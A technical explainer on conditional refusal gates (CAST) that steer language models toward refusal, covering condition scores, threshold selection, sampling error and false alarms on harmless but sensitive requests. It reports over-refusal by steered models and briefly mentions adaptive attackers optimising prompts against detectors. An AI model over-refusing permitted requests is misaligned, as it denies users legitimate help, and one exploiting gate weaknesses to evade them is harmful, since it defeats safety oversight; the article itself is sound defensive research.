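# Setting the Detection Threshold of a Conditional Refusal Gate When Attackers Adapt

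## How a conditional refusal gate works

A conditional refusal gate is a safety component inside a language model. It uses the values the model computes while processing a prompt to calculate a single score for how harmful the request looks, then compares that score with a threshold. If the score crosses the threshold, the gate alters the rest of the computation so that the model refuses. Otherwise the model runs as it would without the gate. The deployer chooses the threshold, which determines how many harmful requests get through and how many harmless ones the model refuses.

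Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training leaves gaps, which are large in some models. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Lee, Padhi and colleagues found that Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with eight billion parameters, refused only 19.3% of 450 harmful test prompts. Retraining a model to close a gap is expensive and can change behaviour unrelated to safety, whereas a gate leaves the model's weights unchanged.

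### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them, so each vector accumulates information from layer to layer. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation, or hidden state, at that layer. Hermes 2 Pro has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's output, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

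Requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers leave different traces in these hidden states, and the difference can serve as a lever. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used a simple recipe. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a steering vector for refusal. To apply it, one adds a multiple of it to the hidden state at every token:

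$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{v}$ is the refusal vector, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is applied. A small $\alpha$ may have no effect, and a large one turns the text into nonsense. Within the workable range, the method takes little compute and has a strong effect.

It is also indiscriminate, since nothing in the formula depends on what the user asked. Lee and colleagues measured the damage by steering seven models towards refusal on every prompt. They used the 450 harmful prompts and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. The figures are percentages of prompts refused, before and after the vector went in:

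| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 98.0 | 1.0 → 91.8 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 → 99.1 | 2.4 → 98.6 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 → 99.3 | 0.2 → 94.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 96.4 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 → 77.1 | 0.6 → 46.0 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 93.3 | 5.2 → 89.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 → 84.4 | 3.0 → 80.6 |

Under this treatment the smaller Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Later work on other models found similar damage, which would make an assistant unfit to deploy. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), steering Falcon-Mamba-7B, a non-transformer model, raised its refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from 12.0% to 86.0%. In *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), always-on steering cut a small Gemma model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice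 test of general knowledge, from 58.4% to 41.2%.

### Conditional activation steering

In 2024, Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy called conditional activation steering (CAST), which they presented at ICLR in 2025. The gate design starts with CAST, which keeps the refusal vector and puts a switch in front of it. The switch has its own vector, the condition vector, which represents a kind of prompt rather than a kind of behaviour.

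Building the condition vector takes a set of contrasting prompts. Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, 4,050 in all, and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They ran every prompt through the model to be protected and, at each layer, averaged its hidden states over all its tokens. Then they subtracted the overall mean and applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most. The first principal component at a layer is that layer's condition vector $\mathbf{c}$. (They extracted the refusal vector in the same way, from 10,000 contrasting pairs that joined ordinary instructions to typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers.)

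The analysis does not use the "harmful" labels. It returns the direction of greatest spread, which separates harmful from harmless prompts only if harmfulness is the main thing that varies in the collection. If the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in length or subject, some of that difference can end up in the condition vector. Lee and colleagues warn that averaging over all tokens could introduce biases related to length.

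When a new prompt arrives, the gate takes its average hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen layer, projects it onto the condition vector, and computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and its own projection:

$$\operatorname{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{h} = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{c}}\,\mathbf{c}, \qquad s = \operatorname{sim}(\mathbf{h}, \operatorname{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\operatorname{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{h}}{|\mathbf{h}|\,|\operatorname{proj}_{\mathbf{c}}\mathbf{h}|}$$

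This number $s$ is the condition score. The expression simplifies to $|\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{h}| / (|\mathbf{c}||\mathbf{h}|)$, the fraction of the hidden state's length that lies along the condition vector, in either direction. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through the tanh function, which squashes large values and, they report, makes the score more predictable.

A step function with threshold $\theta$ turns the score into a yes or a no, and the answer multiplies the refusal vector:

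$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + f(s)\cdot\alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

When $f(s)=1$, the formula reduces to the unconditional one, and when $f(s)=0$, the gate adds nothing. The gate checks the score and adds the refusal vector at different layers. In Hermes 2 Pro, it checks the score at layer 7 and adds the vector at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24.

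A gate can also fire when the score is below the threshold. At layer 7 of Hermes 2 Pro, harmful prompts have the lower similarity, so the gate fires when the score is below 0.048. Multiplying score and threshold by minus one turns such a gate into an ordinary one, so one can treat a higher condition score as more harmful without loss of generality. Anyone who sets up a gate should still check the direction, because the wrong one makes the gate refuse the prompts it should let through. This mistake is easy to make with IBM's *CAST*, a module of the company's steering toolkit, because its setting "smaller" means that the threshold is smaller than the score, so the gate fires on high scores. Useful thresholds also differ between models. They lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, while for Zephyr the harmfulness condition worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Lee and colleagues found the layer,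 direction and threshold by a search over labelled prompts.

The gate checks the score once, during the first pass, when the model reads the prompt. If it fires, it adds the refusal vector to every later pass, which influences every token of the answer. IBM's code stores the result of that first comparison and does not repeat it. One reason is speed, which *C-ΔΘ* (2026) mentions in describing its own run of the official CAST code. Bosco and Srinivasan, whose gate also makes one decision per prompt, give another reason. The tokens that follow a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate that kept checking would keep firing and push all generations towards refusal. Because the gate checks only once, a wrong decision affects the whole answer. A harmful prompt that scores just under the threshold gets an entirely unsteered answer, even if the harm is plain by the second sentence, and a harmless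 prompt that scores just over it gets the push towards refusal on every token.

By 2026 CAST had become a regular baseline. *TERM* (2026) includes it among five steering-based defences, Canesse and colleagues include it among four methods, and *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery* (2026) applies it to models that take images as well as text. But papers do not always use the name for the same gate. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) drops the condition vector and uses a gate that fires when the cosine similarity to a benign reference falls below 0.3. Bosco and Srinivasan kept CAST's steering but triggered it with their own detector, a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to labelled prompts). A bad score for "CAST" in a results table may therefore come from a different gate than the one Lee and colleagues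 built.

### Four outcomes and the rates that count them

A prompt is harmful or harmless, and the gate fires or stays silent, which gives four cases:

| | Gate fires | Gate stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | correct firing | miss |
| Harmless prompt | false alarm | correct silence |

Suppose a team tests a gate on 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and it fires on 170 of the harmful prompts and 30 of the harmless ones. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful prompts on which the gate fires, here 170 out of 200, or 85%. The remaining 15% is the *miss rate*. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts on which the gate fires, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

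The false-positive rate of 3% and the detection rate of 85% form the gate's *operating point* at its current threshold. If the team lowers the threshold, every prompt that crossed the old one still crosses the new one, so neither rate can fall. For example, the gate might now fire on 120 harmless and 190 harmful prompts, which would move the operating point to 12% and 95%. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) is the line through all the operating points that one gate can reach, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. It runs from the corner where the gate never fires to the corner where it always does. The team picks a point on this curve when it sets the threshold, and would need a different score to reach a point off the curve.

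The *AUROC*, the area under the curve, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. For example, if two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

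The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can make two gates look more alike than they are in use. Bosco and Srinivasan compared two harm detectors for Falcon-Mamba, one transferred from another model and one fitted to a handful of labelled prompts. They tested both on a category of harm that neither had seen in Falcon-Mamba. The AUROCs differed by only 0.03 to 0.05, but with thresholds that allowed 5.0% false alarms, the transferred detector caught 74.2% of the harmful prompts and the other caught 62.8%.

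### Firing is not refusing

All of these rates describe the gate. Users meet the whole system, and what they notice is whether it refuses. The two come apart in both directions, because a model can refuse without any help from the gate and can also fail to refuse when the gate has fired. If $d$ is the detection rate, the share of harmful prompts that the system refuses is

$$R = d\,r_{\text{fire}} + (1-d)\,r_{\text{silent}}$$

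where $r_{\text{fire}}$ is the share refused among the prompts on which the gate fires and $r_{\text{silent}}$ the share refused among the rest. With the false-positive rate in place of $d$, and harmless prompts in place of harmful ones, the same formula gives the rate of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests by the system as a whole. For a given model and refusal vector, the threshold decides only which prompts fall into which group.

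A large share of refusals can come from the model itself, without steering. Unsteered Qwen 1.5 32B refused 80.7% of Lee and colleagues' harmful prompts. Canesse and colleagues built their test from requests that each model had already answered, plus close variants, and the unsteered models still refused between 18% and 40% of the set. On OR-Bench-hard, a collection of harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, Bosco and Srinivasan report a false-positive rate of 21%, while the gated system refused 46.3%. False positives can account for at most 21 points of that, so at least 25 points must come from refusals the model would make without the gate, which no threshold setting would remove.

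Steering can fail to produce a refusal even after the gate fires, which is easiest to see when the refusal vector is applied to every prompt. Danube 3 Chat, steered this way, refused 77.1% of the harmful prompts, so even a gate that detected every harmful prompt would have left more than a fifth unrefused at that setting. Steering may also occasionally undo a refusal. Qwen 1.5 32B refused ten fewer harmful prompts out of 450 under always-on steering than with the gate in place, though a gap of that size could be noise. In Bosco and Srinivasan's run of CAST on Falcon-Mamba, the text mostly collapsed into repetition when the gate fired, giving neither a refusal nor a usable answer, and only 9.5% of the completions were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan supplied their own detector, so this result is evidence against the steering but doesn't show how good CAST's own condition score is.

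Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if either a trained classifier or a list of phrases flagged it. The list contains "sorry" and "i cannot", but also "illegal", "harm" and "violence", which may well appear in a compliant answer to a harmful question, so their refusal rates on harmful prompts are probably somewhat too high. Recording when a gate fires is a better way to measure its error rates than inferring them from refusals.

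### Fixed prompts and prompts that respond

Every rate also depends on the prompts used to measure it. In a *static evaluation*, the testers choose a fixed set of prompts before they build the defence, or at least without regard to it. Lee and colleagues' test on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts is an example. In an *adaptive attack*, an attacker revises the prompts in response to the defence. Bosco and Srinivasan, for instance, consider an adversary who can optimise the prompt against the detector but cannot change the detector or the model's weights.

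An attack is adaptive when the attacker works against the detector, so an attack can be new without being adaptive. Bosco and Srinivasan test their detector separately against kinds of attack absent from its training and against an adaptive attacker. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 prompts that the adaptive attacker had revised, but the same attack weakened a transformer's detector.

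## Choosing the threshold from labelled prompts

To set a threshold, a developer needs a calibration set, a collection of prompts already labelled harmful or harmless. The developer runs each prompt through the model once, records its condition score, and from then on works with two lists of numbers. For any candidate threshold $\theta$, the share of harmless scores above it estimates the false-positive rate, $\mathrm{FPR}(\theta)$, and the share of harmful scores above it estimates the detection rate, $d(\theta)$. Choosing $\theta$ to obtain stated error rates is *threshold calibration*. (Statisticians also use "calibration" for making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which is a different job.)

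The two lists show which operating points are available. They don't settle which one to take, and the common rules for deciding can land far apart on the same scores. An invented example shows how far. Suppose harmless prompts have condition scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0, harmful prompts have scores that follow one with mean 3, and both have standard deviation 1. Writing $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function,

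$$\mathrm{FPR}(\theta) = 1-\Phi(\theta), \qquad d(\theta) = \Phi(3-\theta), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98.$$

This score is good but plausible. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.972 to 0.993 for linear probes trained on labelled prompts from six chat models.

### Four selection rules

The easiest option is to leave the threshold where training put it. A linear probe converts its weighted sum of activations, called the logit, into a probability of harm. By default it fires when that probability exceeds one half, which happens when the logit exceeds zero. In the example, a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would learn the logit $3s - 4.5$ for a prompt with score $s$. This is zero at $s = 1.5$, the midpoint between the two means. *Dr. No* (2026), a method for making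 vision-language models abstain from unanswerable questions, also centres its gate midway between the scores of questions the model should decline and those it should answer. The steering strength rises along an S-shaped curve around that centre instead of switching on at once.

The score at which the probe's probability reaches one half depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the training set. With ten harmless prompts for every harmful one, the probe's logit would drop by $\ln 10$ at every score and its default threshold would move from 1.5 to 2.27, even if the prompts were otherwise the same.

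Another common rule picks the threshold with the best F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and the detection rate. In terms of correct firings $tp$, false alarms $fp$ and misses $fn$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn} = \frac{2\pi d(\theta)}{\pi d(\theta) + \pi + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}(\theta)},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts in the calibration set. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where the maximum lies. If $p_1(s)$ and $p_0(s)$ are the densities of harmful and harmless scores, the best rule fires exactly when

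$$\frac{\pi\,p_1(s)}{(1-\pi)\,p_0(s)} \;\ge\; J, \qquad J = \frac{tp}{tp+fp+fn}.$$

The left-hand side is the odds that a prompt with score $s$ is harmful. The right-hand side measures the gate's own performance at the best threshold, so one has to solve for the threshold and the performance together. In the example, with balanced classes, the odds are $e^{3s-4.5}$ and the solution is $J \approx 0.875$ at $\theta \approx 1.46$, where F1 is 0.933. The probability of harm at that threshold is 0.467, or half the F1 score. By a corollary from Lipton and colleagues, the probability at the best threshold is always half the F1 score when the probabilities are accurate.

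The formula also shows how F1 weighs misses against false alarms. Firing when the odds of harm exceed $J$ is the right policy if a miss is $1/J$ times as bad as a false alarm, here 1.14 times. Nobody chose this ratio; it depends on how well the score separates the classes. A worse score lowers $J$, which oddly makes the gate fire more readily. Lipton and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, when the score carries no information, the gate maximizes expected F1 by firing on everything. On balanced data such a gate gets an F1 of 0.667, which is the proper baseline for judging published F1 scores.

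F1 also depends heavily on the class mix. If one prompt in 1,000 in the example were harmful, the best-F1 threshold would be 3.35, and the gate would catch only 36% of harmful prompts. The rule is statistically sound when the mix is fixed. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012), a theoretical comparison of ways to maximise F1 and related scores, shows that the threshold that scores best on training data converges on the best available threshold as the sample grows.

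A developer who cares mainly about false alarms can fix their rate directly. The *benign quantile* rule takes a tolerated share $\alpha$ (from here on a rate, no longer the steering strength) and sets

$$\theta_\alpha = \text{the smallest } t \text{ such that at most a share } \alpha \text{ of harmless calibration scores exceeds } t.$$

In the example, $\alpha = 1\%$ gives $\theta = 2.33$ and a detection rate of 75%. Raising $\alpha$ to 5% lowers the threshold to 1.64 and increases detection to 91%, while lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1% raises the threshold to 3.09 and reduces detection to 46%. Even at $\alpha = 1\%$, the gate fires on about 10,000 of every million harmless prompts.

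The quantile rule needs no harmful prompts, which helps when the next kind of attack is unknown. Chen and colleagues also learn the score itself from safe prompts, flagging whatever looks unlike them. Their method separates harmful from safe prompts less well than supervised probes do. One version of their detector reached AUROCs between 0.762 and 0.937 on models where the probes reached at least 0.972. A fixed false-positive rate also makes gates comparable. When Chen and colleagues ranked detectors by the share of harmful prompts caught at 5% false positives, the order was less consistent across models than the order by AUROC. A limit on false positives can also guide the tuning of a whole system. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tunes the strength of an edit to a model's weights so that refusals of harmful prompts peak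 while refusals of harmless prompts stay below 10%, or 15% for health and legal topics.

The least-cost rule makes the developer state how bad each error is. If $\pi$ now stands for the share of harmful prompts in real traffic, and $c_{\text{miss}}$ and $c_{\text{fa}}$ for the costs of a miss and a false alarm, the expected cost per prompt is

$$C(\theta) = \pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,(1-d(\theta)) + (1-\pi)\,c_{\text{fa}}\,\mathrm{FPR}(\theta).$$

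It is lowest when the gate fires on every score for which

$$\frac{p_1(s)}{p_0(s)} > \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{fa}}}{\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

In the example, this gives $\theta = 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\lambda$. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, $\lambda$ is 9.99 and the threshold is 2.27.

Google DeepMind uses a rule of this form. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers treat a logit of zero as the boundary the probe should learn, but choose the working threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false-positive and miss rates on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false positives from ordinary traffic. The weight on each error rate combines the base rate with how harmful that error is. In the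 example, the false-positive rate would get 9.99 times the weight of the miss rate.

The table compares the rules in the invented example. The last column weights a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 100, in traffic with one harmful prompt per 1,000.

| Rule | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1, balanced classes | 1.46 | 7.3% | 93.9% | 79 |
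| Midpoint | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 73 |
| Benign quantile, 5% | 1.64 | 5.0% | 91.2% | 59 |
| Least cost | 2.27 | 1.2% | 76.8% | 35 |
| Benign quantile, 1% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75.0% | 35 |

A gate that never fired would have a loss of 100 on this scale, so the best-F1 threshold forgoes most of the benefit the score could bring. The 1% quantile gives almost the same loss as the optimum, because the loss curve is flat near its minimum. This flatness helps the developer, because the inputs to the minimum-loss rule are guesses. If a miss is only as bad as ten false alarms, the best threshold rises to 3.03 and the gate catches less than half of harmful prompts; if it is as bad as 1,000, the threshold falls to 1.50. If the model itself refuses four in five of the harmful prompts that the gate lets past, the threshold should rise by 0.54, because a miss then does a fifth of the damage.

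### CAST's grid search

Lee and colleagues chose the best-F1 rule for CAST. Their search takes the condition vector as given, runs all the labelled prompts through the model, and records each prompt's similarity score at every candidate layer. It then tries every combination of layer, threshold and direction (firing above or below the threshold) and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. The code can also combine layers, so that the gate fires if any of them meets the condition. Lee and colleagues say they restricted the search to the first half of each model's layers, although the setting they list for Danube 3 Chat is layer 15 of 24.

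The search used the same data that produced the condition vector: the 4,050 synthetic harmful prompts and the Alpaca instructions paired with them. For the test, they took 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and 500 other Alpaca instructions. These are the settings that the search found, with the percentages of test prompts that the gated models refused:

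| Model | Layer checked | Gate fires when score is | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 7 | below 0.048 | 83.3% | 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 8 | below 0.065 | 83.3% | 3.0% |
| Zephyr Beta | 2 | above 0.558 | 88.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 8 | above 0.031 | 90.7% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 Chat | 15 | above 0.05 | 69.8% | 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 8 | below 0.04 | 86.2% | 6.0% |
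| Qwen 1.5 32B | 7 | above 0.139 | 86.7% | 3.2% |

When steered on every prompt, Hermes 2 Pro refused 91.8% of harmless prompts. With the gate, it refused only 2.4% of them and still refused 83.3% of harmful prompts. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts was between those of two safety-trained models that Lee and colleagues tested for reference, Llama 3.1 8B (76.2%) and Llama 2 Chat 13B (88.4%).

The refusal rates also give lower bounds on the gate's errors. Always-on steering made Hermes 2 Pro refuse 98.0% of the harmful prompts, 14.7 points more than gated steering did. If a prompt gets the same answer whether the gate or a permanent setting applies the refusal vector, the lost refusals can only come from prompts on which the gate didn't fire, so it missed at least 14.7% of the harmful prompts. By the same reasoning, it fired on at least 1.4% of the harmless prompts, because refusals rose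 from 1.0% without steering to 2.4% with the gate. The minimum miss rate is 15.8% for NeuralDaredevil and 11.1% for Zephyr.

A threshold chosen for one model is useless on another. Zephyr's is 18 times that of the smaller Qwen 1.5 model, and using the Qwen value of 0.031 on Zephyr would probably make its gate fire on nearly everything. Thresholds also differ within a model family, since the larger Qwen 1.5 model's is 0.139. According to Lee and colleagues, the range of similarity values depends mostly on the model and less on the topic of the condition vector. A developer can still reuse the rule for choosing the threshold by running it again on the new model's scores.

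Moving the threshold changes how strict the gate is. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram but "do not explore it further", so their results give one operating point per model. A deployer who wanted to halve the false alarms could not tell from these results how many more harmful prompts would get through.

### What the search takes for granted

Each harmful prompt in the calibration set came with one harmless partner, so the search maximised F1 as though half of all traffic were harmful. In the worked example, that assumption gives a threshold of 1.46, but the right threshold for the stated base rate and severity of each error is 2.27. A reader can't correct CAST's thresholds in the same way without the score distributions, but a gate tuned on balanced data fires too often when harmful prompts are rare and a miss isn't enormously worse than a false alarm.

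The harmless prompts were also easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. One pair in the data consists of a request for insults to use on a mother-in-law and a request for three reasons why robots matter in manufacturing. Almost any feature, including tone, would separate the two. The threshold only has to let prompts like the second through, and the search never tests it on harmless requests that sound harmful.

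Bosco and Srinivasan trained their probe with harder negatives, taken from the harmless half of XSTest, a set of safe requests worded to sound dangerous. On a version in which harmful and harmless prompts shared sentence structure and wording, a classifier using only surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, while the probe scored 0.99. Yet when they held out the hardest XSTest category completely, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.78, so separation on one kind of difficult prompt doesn't guarantee it on another. Such prompts are also easily left out at the calibration stage. For Google's probes, Kramár and colleagues included hard harmless examples in the training and test data but not in the validation data on which they set the threshold.

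CAST's harmful test prompts may have been easy as well. Lee and colleagues created the calibration prompts by giving a language model each harmful prompt in Sorry-Bench and asking it for ten more of the same type. The test prompts also came from Sorry-Bench, so the calibration set, as described, consists of close variations on prompts from the same benchmark. The 83.3% refusal rate therefore probably overstates how often gated Hermes 2 Pro would refuse harmful requests from another source.

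The search also tries so many settings that the highest F1 will be partly luck. For a model with 32 layers, searching half the layers, two directions and, say, 100 thresholds gives 3,200 combinations. The search also scored these settings on the prompts used to build the condition vector, which further inflates their F1 scores. The legal-advice condition for Hermes 2 Pro shows a small sign of instability. Lee and colleagues list layer 4 and a threshold of 0.021 for it, while IBM's demonstration of the same method uses layer 7 and 0.038, with an F1 of 0.829. Differences in the data may explain this. The margins in the demonstration are also thin. Its four ordinary prompts score between 0.039 and 0.042 and its four legal ones between 0.030 and 0.035, so the closest ordinary prompt is only 0.0014 away from triggering a refusal.

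Picking the best of many candidates can work. Kramár and colleagues trained probes from many random starting points and chose the best, since the probes differed widely. They report that this improved results on the test data as well as the validation data. They could check this because the datasets shared no prompts and every test set contained a different kind of data from that used for training and selection.

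When Kasliwal and colleagues ran CAST on six Llama and Gemma models, using prompts in five categories of harm from Lee and colleagues' own data, the results varied far more than in the original table. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gated model refused 81.8% of prompts about crime and 1.8% of harmless ones, much as in the original work. On Llama 3.2 3B, it refused only 9.8% of harmful sexual prompts. On Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the crime gate refused 48.6% of harmless prompts and 65.4% of harmful ones, exactly the rates they report with steering always on. A gate that fired on every prompt would produce that match, and a search for the best F1 ends up with such a gate when the score doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They ran each configuration only once, so individual figures should be treated with caution, but failures this large are unlikely to be noise.

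### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen calibration set gives only an estimate of the threshold. Suppose a developer wants a 1% false-positive rate and has 200 harmless prompts. Two prompts may score above the threshold, so it is set at the third-highest score and depends heavily on a few unusual prompts. In 95% of such samples, the true false-positive rate would be between 0.3% and 3.6%. In the worked example, that range corresponds to thresholds from 2.74 down to 1.80 and detection rates from 60% to 88%.

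For larger samples, a standard approximation gives the typical error of an estimated quantile:

$$\text{standard error of } \theta_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{p_0(\theta_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of harmless prompts and $p_0(\theta_\alpha)$ is the density of harmless scores at the threshold. Because the density is in the denominator, the error grows as the threshold moves into the thin tail of the distribution, where a developer who wants few false alarms must put it. In the example, with $\alpha = 1\%$, the standard error is 0.26 with 200 prompts and 0.04 with 10,000.

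Setting the threshold at the third-highest of 200 scores also introduces a small bias, because the false-positive rate then averages $3/201$, or 1.5%, across repeated samples instead of the intended 1%. Using the second-highest score brings the average to $2/201$, almost exactly 1%. The rate for a developer's one sample can still be higher than the average. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 200 scores, where no calibration prompt is flagged, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 1.5%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence requires 299 harmless prompts, all scoring at or below the threshold.

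These calculations apply to a rank chosen in advance. A developer who looks through the scores and then picks a threshold needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, which the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides. If $\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}(\theta)$ is the rate measured on $n$ independent harmless prompts, then

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_\theta \big|\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}(\theta) - \mathrm{FPR}(\theta)\big| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

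The inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution. For 200 prompts and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.096, so a measured rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate of up to 10.6%. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one percentage point takes about 18,400 prompts. The bound is loose in the tails, where the actual error is usually much smaller, but it remains valid however many thresholds the developer tries.

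The bound also shows how much a larger sample can reduce a grid search's optimism. Trying more thresholds at one layer doesn't change the bound. Searching 16 layers multiplies the right-hand side by 16, which raises $\varepsilon$ from 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points with 4,050 harmless prompts and from 9.6 to 12.7 with 200. The number of settings is therefore a minor concern for a search as large as CAST's but a serious one for a small team with a few hundred prompts. This calculation assumes that the condition vector was fixed before the calibration prompts were drawn. CAST's wasn't, so its developers would need fresh harmless prompts to claim the bound.

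All of this limits false positives but not misses, because the harmless scores contain no information about harmful ones. In the example, a threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of harmful prompts when their mean score is 3. If a subtler kind of request had a mean of 2, the same threshold would catch only 37%, and the false-positive rate would still be 1%. A developer can bound misses by applying the same inequality to harmful scores, but that bound holds only for harmful prompts drawn independently from the same source as the calibration prompts.

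## False alarms on sensitive but harmless requests

A false-positive rate averages over all harmless prompts, but some are far more likely than others to set off a gate. These include *sensitive harmless requests*, which are legitimate requests whose wording or subject resembles that of harmful ones. In three invented examples, a nurse asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a 15-kilogram child, a system administrator with two hundred laptops to protect asks how thieves get data off stolen ones, and a novelist asks for a scene in which a woman poisons her business partner at dinner.

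Sensitive but harmless requests tend to score close to the threshold because developers build the condition score from harmful prompts and everyday instructions, which differ in subject, vocabulary and purpose. A condition vector that reflects all three differences separates the two groups better than one that reflects purpose alone, so training doesn't single out purpose. The nurse's question shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with a poisoner's, and differs mainly in purpose. In the invented example from the previous section, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3. If subject and vocabulary account for two of those three points, sensitive harmless requests average 2, which is close to most of the thresholds in that example (1.46 to 2.33).

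### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose the gate in the example handles a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the best-F1 threshold of 1.46, it catches about 939 harmful prompts and fires on about 72,700 harmless ones, or 77 false alarms for every harmful prompt caught. At the 1% threshold of 2.33, it catches about 750 and fires on about 9,990, or 13 false alarms for every harmful prompt caught. Raising the threshold from 1.46 to 2.33 therefore misses about 189 more harmful prompts but avoids about 62,700 false alarms, or about 330 for each additional harmful prompt missed.

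To see who gets the false alarms, suppose also that 3% of the harmless prompts are sensitive, with scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The other 97% make up the rest of the original harmless curve, so the totals above don't change. Per million prompts, the gate then fires on:

| Threshold | Harmful (of 1,000) | Sensitive harmless (of 29,970) | Other harmless (of 969,030) |
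|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 939 | 25,800 (86%) | 46,900 (4.8%) |
| 2.23 | 780 | 9,750 (33%) | 3,230 (0.33%) |
| 2.33 | 750 | 7,700 (26%) | 2,290 (0.24%) |

A gate with a false-positive rate of 1% therefore fires on a quarter of the sensitive requests. Lowering its threshold from 2.33 to 2.23 catches about 30 more harmful prompts and adds about 2,990 false alarms. About 2,050 of those false alarms are on sensitive requests, which make up only 3% of harmless prompts. The exact shares depend on the invented distributions, but the pattern holds whenever sensitive requests cluster near the threshold and ordinary ones score well below it.

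### XSTest and OR-Bench

Measuring this effect requires test prompts that are harmless but look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 handwritten ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in an innocent sense ("kill time") or with an innocent target (weeds in a garden). Others place violence in a video game, ask for the definition of a crime, or request private details about a fictional character. All are single-sentence questions in English. The suite also has 200 unsafe prompts, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. These change the safe prompts as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

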